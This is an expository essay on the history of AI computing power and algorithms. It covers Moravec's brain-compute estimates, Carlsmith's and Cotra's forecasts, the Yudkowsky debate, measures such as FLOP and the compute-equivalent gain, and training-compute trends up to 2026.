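# Hardware, software and their interaction in AI progress since the Lisp machines

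## How computing power and programming methods can reinforce each other

Computers and the methods people use to program them have both improved enormously since the 1950s. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) came from faster machines and how much from better methods, and about whether either would have achieved much without the other.

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers wrote symbolic programs, which stored knowledge as facts and if-then rules. Many used Lisp, a language that handled logical expressions particularly well, as Hooker (2020) noted in *The Hardware Lottery*. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built Lisp machines, single-user computers that ran Lisp efficiently, but ordinary computers later displaced them.

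People who look back on this history often claim that early AI lacked computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), put the brain's power at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). His book *ROBOT* (1998) puts the typical AI program at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. People also often claim that later progress needed hardware and software together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes computing budgets and algorithms as "tightly coupled" forces. Hooker makes the related point that most of the algorithms needed for deep neural networks, the basis of today's AI, existed for decades before researchers had hardware that suited them. Both claims sound plausible, but they are hard to test until someone specifies, in measurable units, what would count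 against them.

### Measuring a computer

MIPS (millions of instructions per second) is the older measure of speed. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching one from memory. The measure is rough because instructions on some machines can do more work than on others. AI researchers now mostly count FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.72 × 0.05, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. "Compute" means the amount of calculation a program uses or a machine can supply.

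A fast machine also needs enough memory to hold the program and its data. Moravec observed that computers had long had about one megabyte (a million bytes) of memory per MIPS, which lets a machine go through its whole memory in about a second. The early Macintoshes all ran at about half a MIPS, but some had less memory than that ratio implies and others had more. The 1984 original had an eighth of a megabyte, and it felt fast but could run only small programs. The last model at that speed had four megabytes, enough for much larger programs, but Moravec called it intolerably slow.

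Data must also travel between the memory and the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can make the trip, and arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves. Together with the processor's peak speed, they set a ceiling:

usable speed ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The roofline model shows how bandwidth and peak speed limit a program's performance. Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts* describes a graph in which bandwidth gives the sloping part of the roof and peak speed gives the flat top. A hypothetical chip might have a peak of 1,000 billion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 100 billion bytes per second. On that chip, a program that performs 2 operations per byte can reach at most 200 billion FLOP/s, a fifth of the peak, and doubling the peak would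 not speed it up. A program that performs 50 operations per byte can, in principle, reach the full peak.

Real programs fall short of even that ceiling because network delays and software overhead also take time. Efficiency is usually measured as the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% during training, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main training phase of Beam, a large language model. Each of Beam's chips had a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so its usable speed was about 470 trillion. Time lost warming up after restarts brought the average down to 18%. The two models differ in design and ran on different chips, so the percentages can't be used to rank the engineers, but they do show that comparing computers by peak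 speed alone can be misleading.

### Neural networks, training and running

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. The network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. A computer sets the weights during training by running the network on many examples, measuring its error (the "loss") and nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Running a trained network means leaving the weights fixed and feeding it new inputs.

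Training takes far more computation. For language models, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of about 2 FLOP per weight to run the network on one token (a word or piece of a word) and about 6 to train on it. The extra operations calculate how each weight should change. Beam has 501.3 billion weights but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, so training takes roughly 140 billion FLOP per token. Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in the main training phase, for a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

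Moravec had already seen in 1998 that this split would let a manufacturer train a program on large computers at a factory and then copy it into robots with much weaker processors. The split also means that "not enough computing power" can refer to too little power to train a network or too little to run one. Researchers may own a machine that could run a good network and still have no way of training one.

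### The compute-equivalent gain

Software progress, in the sense that matters here, means better algorithms, training methods or data that reach the same result with less compute. To put different improvements on one scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked of each one how much extra training compute would have helped as much. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues allow this gain to vary with the amount of compute. In their definition, f(C) is the number for which

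the new method, using compute C / f(C), matches the result of the old method using compute C.

Suppose an old method needs 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new method needs 10²⁰. Then the gain, f(5 × 10²⁰), is 5. If the old method needs 2 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a much better score and the new one needs only 10²², the gain at that scale is 20. A gain that changes with the amount of compute is called scale-dependent. If the old method stops improving altogether, f is undefined beyond that point, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

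The gain is measured in operations, not time, so it misses the benefit of FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out a central step in modern language models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements is also unreliable. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but when they tested the improvements together, the gain was 7.9.

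### Three ways for hardware and software gains to combine

In the simplest case, the gains from hardware and software are independent, so neither makes the other more valuable. If a new machine supplies 100 times the compute and a new method is worth a factor of 5 at every scale, together they are worth 500 times the old compute. Researchers often call this product "effective compute", as a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI explains. On a graph of capability against compute, the new method shifts the whole line to the left by the same distance.

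Programmers can also rewrite a program to exploit a particular chip. While training Beam, Reflection AI's engineers found that one small routine was occupying so much of each chip that it delayed communication between chips. Switching to a different version of the routine cut the time for each training step by 10%. The compute-equivalent gain was zero, because the network did the same arithmetic, and the switch might not have helped on another chip. Engineers sometimes change the network to suit the chip as well. Reflection AI halved one dimension of Beam's design, from 256 to 128, partly because the available routines for its new chips supported the smaller size better. Its tests showed no loss of quality.

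The strongest kind of reinforcement comes from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of loss, or prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Bigger machines make such a method more valuable, which in turn gives researchers more reason to buy bigger machines. Researchers with only small machines might reasonably conclude that the new method is hardly worth adopting.

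### The two-by-two test

One way to look for reinforcement is to run an old and a new program on an old and a new machine, in all four combinations. Medical researchers use the same layout for drugs: in the trials that Walter and Belo (2023) analyse in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. Here are some invented results, in puzzles solved per hour:

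| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10 | 30 |
| New program | 40 | 90 |

The new machine alone adds 20 puzzles and the new program alone adds 30. If the effects simply added up, the two together would solve 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. They solve 90, which is more than the sum. But the new machine alone also multiplies the score by 3, and the new program alone multiplies it by 4. If the effects multiplied, the two together would solve 10 × 3 × 4 = 120, so 90 is less than the product. The same four numbers show a positive interaction by one standard and a negative one by the other. (An interaction is the part of a joint improvement that the separate effects don't account for.)

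This happens with real data too. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the risk of lung cancer per thousand people as 1.1 for those who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 6.7 for asbestos alone, 9.5 for smoking alone and 45 for both. The risk of 45 is higher than the 15 or so predicted by adding the effects, but lower than the 58 or so predicted by multiplying them. The tutorial also notes that whenever both factors have some effect, there must be an interaction by at least one of these two standards. So saying only that hardware and software "interact" tells us very little beyond that both matter.

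When the outcome is effective compute, a claim that hardware and software reinforce each other in AI should require their combined gain to exceed the product of their separate gains. Exceeding the sum is too weak a test, because independent gains can do it. In the example of independent gains, the new machine multiplied effective compute by 100 and the new method by 5. Adding the separate improvements predicts 1 + 99 + 4 = 104 times the old compute, but the actual figure is 500, even though neither improvement helped the other. The method whose gain grew from 5 on the old machine to 20 on the new one meets the stricter test. If the old machine supplies 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one 10²², the combination is worth 2 × 10²³ FLOP of the old method, or 2,000 times the starting point, which is four times the product of the separate gains.

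The sum is still useful for deciding where an improvement does the most good. VanderWeele and Knol use the example of a scarce drug, which should go to the group of patients in which it cures the most people, whatever the ratios. In the puzzle table, the new program adds 30 solved puzzles on the old machine and 60 on the new one, so the owner of the new machine gains more solved puzzles, even though the program multiplies that owner's score by a smaller factor.

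Whether gains appear to reinforce each other depends as much on the outcome measured as on the standard chosen. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Then the factor of 100 is worth 20 points, the factor of 5 about 7, and the two together about 27. The same gains multiply when measured in effective compute but add when measured in points, so a reported interaction is incomplete without its unit.

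Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a real test of this kind on programs that solve logic puzzles. They warn that nobody can fully separate the effects of hardware and software, because programmers tune new programs to new hardware and engineers design hardware with current programs in mind. A new program may therefore do badly on an old machine because the machine lacks a feature the programmers relied on.

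If early AI lacked only computing power, the table should show a large improvement when an old program runs on a new machine. If progress needed hardware and software together, changing only one of them should help fairly little, and changing both should help by more than the product of the two separate gains. However, running an old program on a new machine only shows what that program could have done with more computing power, not what its programmers would have written if they had owned the faster machine and spent ten years experimenting on it.

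## Estimates of how far early computers fell short of the brain

Moravec based his figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most nervous tissue, and by the 1990s roboticists had programs that did some of its work. He counted the instructions those programs used and scaled the count up to the whole brain.

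### From the retina to the brain

The nerve that leaves the retina has about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, which Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treated as one detection of an edge or a movement. The retina gets through about ten images a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection. So the retina's work comes to

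1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A typical AI computer before 1990 ran at about 1 MIPS, a speed that Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compared to that of an insect's brain. By this estimate, such a computer was 100 million times too slow to match the human brain.

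Moravec meant that 100 million MIPS could run very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not that it could simulate every neuron. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows only 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, and a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second.

The scaling step is rough. It assumes that brain tissue does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and even the ratio of their sizes is uncertain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which would make the 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain 30,000 times larger, not 100,000.

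One of Moravec's two cross-checks on his estimate used Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its special-purpose chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would have, about 1/30 of the figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case his near-even match with Deep Blue supports the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if the retina calculation had come out ten times higher or lower, 1/300 or 1/3 would probably have sounded plausible too.

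The other cross-check uses memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Moravec supposed that each one stores about a byte. That makes 100 million megabytes, which corresponds to 100 million MIPS at the usual ratio of one megabyte per MIPS. This agrees well with the estimate being checked, but the byte per synapse is a guess, and the ratio varies between devices. Moravec pointed out that video processors have far less memory for their speed and time-lapse security cameras far more.

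### Moravec's earlier and later figures

Moravec had been making this argument since the 1970s, with smaller numbers. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He supposed that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations to a million-point image, ten times a second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, so it was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow. He then lowered this estimate to about 100,000, because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

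Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a later version of the essay, finds a similar gap by counting neurons. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, the brain can generate 40 trillion bits of new information per second. The PDP-10 could generate at most 27 million, so the brain was again more than a million times faster.

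Much of that gap came from how engineers had organised the machine. Moravec estimated that a processor made of 100,000 switching devices could in principle generate a trillion bits per second, only 40 times short of the brain, if someone rewired it for each new task. A general-purpose computer gives up most of this capacity so that people can reprogram it easily. Software could widen the gap as well. Running the vision programs in interpreted Lisp, which the machine translates as it goes, would have taken 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s.

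In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold over twenty years because he changed his method. In the 1970s he counted switching operations and put the brain at about 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

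His forecasts changed too. In 1978 he expected human-equivalent computing power to be available for a million dollars within ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected it in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, and by the late 1990s in a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough attempt at the same question is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task the brain can perform, given the right software. The table gives the results from his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

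| Method | Starting point | Result for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons, plus learning | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ calculations per second |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Functional | Neural networks that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | About 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at most |
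| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | From 10¹⁴ or less up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he judged that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the simple model leaves something out, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought this range would probably cover learning and the brain's slower chemical signals too, though not every expert agreed.

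Moravec's functional method estimates the computation a program needs to imitate one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith objected that the retina, the part Moravec used, does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although they may use far more arithmetic than necessary. The scaling factor from retina to brain also ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy.

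The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain may not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic, so this isn't a strict ceiling on what it does, but several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the true requirement was far lower.

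Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ is required below 10%. The minimum could be much lower than the amount that is enough. He compared the problem to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

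Moravec's 10¹⁴ falls inside Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but instructions convert only loosely to FLOP. Many instructions do no arithmetic. A computer without circuits for fractional numbers needs many instructions to perform one FLOP, while a single instruction on a GPU (a graphics processing unit, a chip with many arithmetic units working in parallel) can trigger many FLOP. The task also matters a lot. Deep Blue was worth 3 million MIPS at chess but only about a thousand at anything else. Carlsmith did not convert Moravec's retina figure from "calculations per second".

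If one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, a 1-MIPS computer was 10 million to 100 billion times slower than the brain, going by Carlsmith's mechanistic range. By the lowest estimate in the table, it was still a million times slower. Even if the conversion is off by a factor of 100, it was at least 10,000 times slower.

### The power of a home computer

Moravec's forecast of brain-scale power in a $1,000 computer in the 2020s has nearly come true, at least for speed. By 2009, according to the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, graphics cards offered a couple of trillion FLOP/s for about $500. The article took Moravec's requirement as about 3 × 10¹³, between his two published figures, and said a hobbyist could afford such a machine. Sixteen cards, at a total of about $8,000, would have been enough. In 2020, Carlsmith noted, a V100 GPU reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. Nvidia's GeForce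 RTX 5090, a card for home computers, has a peak of about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

Memory has not kept up. The card holds 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of the 100 million megabytes that Moravec attributed to the brain. At one byte each, the weights of Beam, the language model described earlier, would fill sixteen such cards. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, whose large brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every synapse. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

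No hobbyist in 2009 built a human-level AI, which is fairly direct evidence that speed wasn't the only thing missing. Defenders of Moravec could reply that a home computer might run such a program but could not have trained it. Carlsmith reports that one image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more.

### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

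In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to include the cost of training in the forecast. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. Her "anchors" are biological quantities that might indicate how much compute that training would take.

Her main method starts by assuming that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She raised this tenfold because she guessed that programs written with 2020 methods would use computation less efficiently than the brain does. A neural network that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run might have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and, based on trends at the time, need about 10¹³ training examples. If each example takes one second of running, training takes roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. A computer just fast enough to run the network would need about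 300,000 years to train it. If the network must act for days or years before anyone can tell whether it did well, each example takes longer and the total rises accordingly.

Other anchors gave very different totals. A brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what Reflection AI used to train Beam. All the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and software progress. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) gives the resulting probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

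### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected comparisons between the computing power of machines and brains in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy too differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain must do in parallel much of what a chip can do in sequence. A chip can imitate parallel work by doing the steps one after another, but neurons are too slow to imitate a long sequence of fast steps. He was therefore confident that a good enough programmer could match the brain with fewer operations than it uses.

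In his account, the arrival date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of computing power, but nobody has one for the other two factors, and an error in any of the three can invalidate the predicted date.

Yudkowsky also proposed a historical test of Cotra's assumption that better software halves the compute needed every two or three years. If that were all better software did, he argued, researchers should be able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, with 2006 methods and only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He thought this plainly false. In the terms used earlier, he denied that the compute-equivalent gain is a fixed number.

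In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that Cotra's calculation gives a rough upper bound, and that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim the forecast didn't make. Karnofsky reasoned that by the time anyone can afford the method the calculation assumes, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. He also defended Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010 to 2020. Most people then thought it was far off, and Karnofsky considered the prediction impressively close for one made decades ahead.

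An upper bound holds only if the compute-heavy approach it assumes works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however much compute was used. Later models improved far beyond that level. They don't settle his exact prediction, because developers changed the training as well as the scale, but they are evidence for Cotra's assumption that more compute would keep improving results.

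*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices. Her large error was in software, where she expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year and the actual gain was about 200%. She also left out the trend towards longer training runs. Altogether, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, which over five years compounds to a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. When John Crox put the updated growth rates into a 2023 revision of Cotra's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

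The biological part of the forecast contributed less to its error than the part about software. Alexander notes that using only the most plausible brain anchor barely changes the result, since the high and low anchors roughly cancel. This partly favors Cotra, but it also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge. It is harder to say which of them was right about a new paradigm. Alexander doesn't count the 2024 shift to models that use more computation on each answer as the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky expected, and he credits smooth growth in effective compute for most of the progress. Someone who does count it could judge the argument differently. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and 2052 looks much too late as a central estimate.

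### Whether the shortfall caused the failures

The fact that early computers had a million or more times less processing power than the brain does not prove that this gap held AI back. John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, made this objection in 1976 in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could probably reach it if people programmed them well enough.

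Moravec had written that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems". McCarthy called this "simply false", and he had a good argument from Moravec's own numbers. A slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one, given enough time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one picture as fully as the brain does. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force method for vision existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

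Waiting two days for one picture is possible, but developing a program at that speed is much harder. Moravec described this difficulty from his work on a camera-guided vehicle. His program took several minutes to process each image, and he often needed tens of images to see whether a change had helped, so one test took hours. He could not test ideas that would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, because each test would have taken days or weeks. Some of these ideas, such as taking pictures at shorter intervals, needed hardly any new code and seemed almost certain to help.

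The Foresight Institute article adds that weak computers pushed researchers towards methods that ran quickly on them, and that much of this effort went into optimising programs before anyone had one that worked. If that is right, a shortage of computing power can later look like a shortage of ideas. McCarthy acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. Determining how much the shortage slowed the search for methods requires evidence about which computers researchers had and what they managed to do when they got faster ones, which measurements of the retina can't provide.

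## What the record of AI researchers' computers shows

Moravec estimated that computing power in general grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to each program rose quickly. If a shortage of computing power held AI back, progress should have been slow before 1990 and faster afterwards, except in any branch of AI that had more powerful computers throughout.

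### Thirty years at about 1 MIPS

Moravec listed the machines that AI researchers typically used. The PDP-10's price comes from his 1978 essay and the rest from his 1998 article.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
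| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $500,000 | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | Not specified | Not specified | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | Not specified | Not specified | 500 MIPS |

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. By 1960 the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed their sponsors, and the US government paid only for medium-sized machines. Funding fell again around 1970, as the Vietnam War wound down and military research shrank. It recovered somewhat in the 1980s, but by then many more groups shared it.

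The price of a typical machine fell several thousandfold between the PDP-6 and the personal computer of 1990, and AI researchers used nearly all of that gain to buy more machines rather than faster ones. Moravec called this dilution. It was partly their choice. In 1978 the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost about 20 times as much, so they offered five times the computing per dollar. Moravec complained at the time that AI researchers were using weaker computers than they had to. He thought they avoided the subject partly because admitting that their machines were inadequate might make AI look impractical and lose them their funding.

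The line is not perfectly flat. Speed could have risen severalfold between the IBM 704 and the PDP-10, because "a good fraction" of 1 MIPS is imprecise. Researchers also had to share a PDP-10, whereas the owner of a Sun-3 had the whole machine, so each person's computing power grew even while machine speed did not.

Dilution ended when the price of 1 MIPS fell to $1,000, because nobody needed a cheaper computer. As prices kept falling after that, AI researchers got faster machines instead, and the power of those machines roughly doubled every year.

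### What faster machines could do

The British mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in the middle of the flat period. In *Part I Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he found little that worked. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy disputed much of the survey but conceded that AI methods were "not nearly ready" to drive a car. The table compares their verdicts with the later successes that Moravec reported.

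| Task | Verdict in the early 1970s | Later result | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | Surprisingly difficult | Programs read most printed and typed text by the end of the 1980s | 10 MIPS |
| Recognising speech | Very limited vocabularies only | Sphinx II handles several thousand words from any English speaker, 1992 | 15 MIPS, plus 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits |
| Proving theorems | Too many combinations to search | EQP proves a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years, 1996 | 50 MIPS for five weeks |
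| Driving | Not nearly ready | Navlab, a self-driving vehicle, makes long road trips, mid-1990s | 100 MIPS |

Moravec found a similar progression in computer vision. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line in live video, at 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He expected that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, because a few programs already did it in about an hour at 10 MIPS, and a machine a thousand times faster would need about four seconds.

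All of these successes came on machines at least ten times as fast as the old standard, which fits the view that computing power had been the obstacle. But Moravec chose the examples, and about twenty years of programming work separate the two columns. EQP's five-week run at 50 MIPS would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS, so no ordinary AI group of the 1970s could have run it. One of the giant scientific computers of 1978 could have finished in about three weeks, if it had enough memory. Suitable hardware may therefore have existed eighteen years before the proof, but AI researchers didn't have regular use of it, and EQP had not yet been written.

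### From hand-written rules to learned parameters

The programs in the right-hand columns also worked differently from their predecessors. Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS, the best results came from code that a programmer had refined by hand to get the most out of each instruction. A 100-MIPS program could weigh its input against a wide range of hypotheses, using many adjustable numbers, or parameters. People are bad at setting that many parameters by hand, but a learning program can set them from examples.

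In the late 1980s, character recognition programs looked for parts of letters with detectors that people had designed. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. In speech recognition, Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx II learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers.

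This is an early sign that hardware changes which methods are worth using. Hand-written rules beat a learning program on a slow machine, where the program has no time to consider many hypotheses, but lose to it on a fast one. The compute-equivalent gain from learning therefore grows with the amount of compute.

The only evidence for a threshold near 100 MIPS is timing, though, and learning sometimes worked on much slower machines. In 1958 Arthur Samuel's checkers program, running on an IBM 704, learned the parameters it used to score board positions, and it later beat a Connecticut champion. Checkers has a small board and fixed rules. Speech was much harder, and Lighthill thought that learning from many speakers was feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits.

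### Computer chess as a comparison

During the decades when most AI researchers used computers of about 1 MIPS, chess programmers had faster ones. A winning chess computer is good advertising, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess at one time or another, and the best programs ran on supercomputers or special-purpose machines.

Chess programs improved greatly. In 1958 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 "played atrociously", in Moravec's words. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against strong club players, on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier programs had used. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Kasparov. Moravec attributed the whole improvement to a handful of good ideas, better stored openings and endings, careful tuning of the scores, and a ten-million-fold increase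 in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

In his review of Lighthill, McCarthy predicted that master-level chess would need more than better search through possible moves. Programs would have to recognise patterns that correspond to a human player's "chess ideas", and probably break a position into smaller problems. He was wrong about chess, and by 2007 he acknowledged in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding" (McCarthy, 2007). He still thought that better understanding would let programs play equally well with far less computation.

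Computer chess, the branch of AI with big computers, advanced while most of the others struggled. This is stronger evidence that hardware mattered than the general trend is, but chess differed from the other branches in other ways too. Its prestige attracted talented programmers and machine designers, and its main method, searching through moves, could use almost any amount of extra speed. A vision researcher with a supercomputer in 1975 might have had no comparable method to run on it.

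### Training compute and chip prices up to 2026

The best data for the years since 1998 are on training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the FLOP used to train each of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 (about 1.5-fold growth a year) and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022 (about 4.4-fold a year).

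The early trend and Moravec's finding can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The trend implies that training compute grew roughly 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while Moravec found that the speed of AI machines hardly changed in those decades. But training compute is speed multiplied by time, and the first training runs were tiny, so compute could grow through longer runs. On the fitted line, a system from 1960 took about 700,000 FLOP and one from 1990 about 80 billion. At one FLOP per instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would finish the first in under a second and the second in about a day. Even at ten instructions per FLOP, the second would take only nine days. The early trend also comes from just 19 systems, all of which learned from data, unlike most AI programs of the time.

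Training compute has continued to grow fast since 2010. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models published between 2010 and 2025 and found that their training compute grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of 5-fold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

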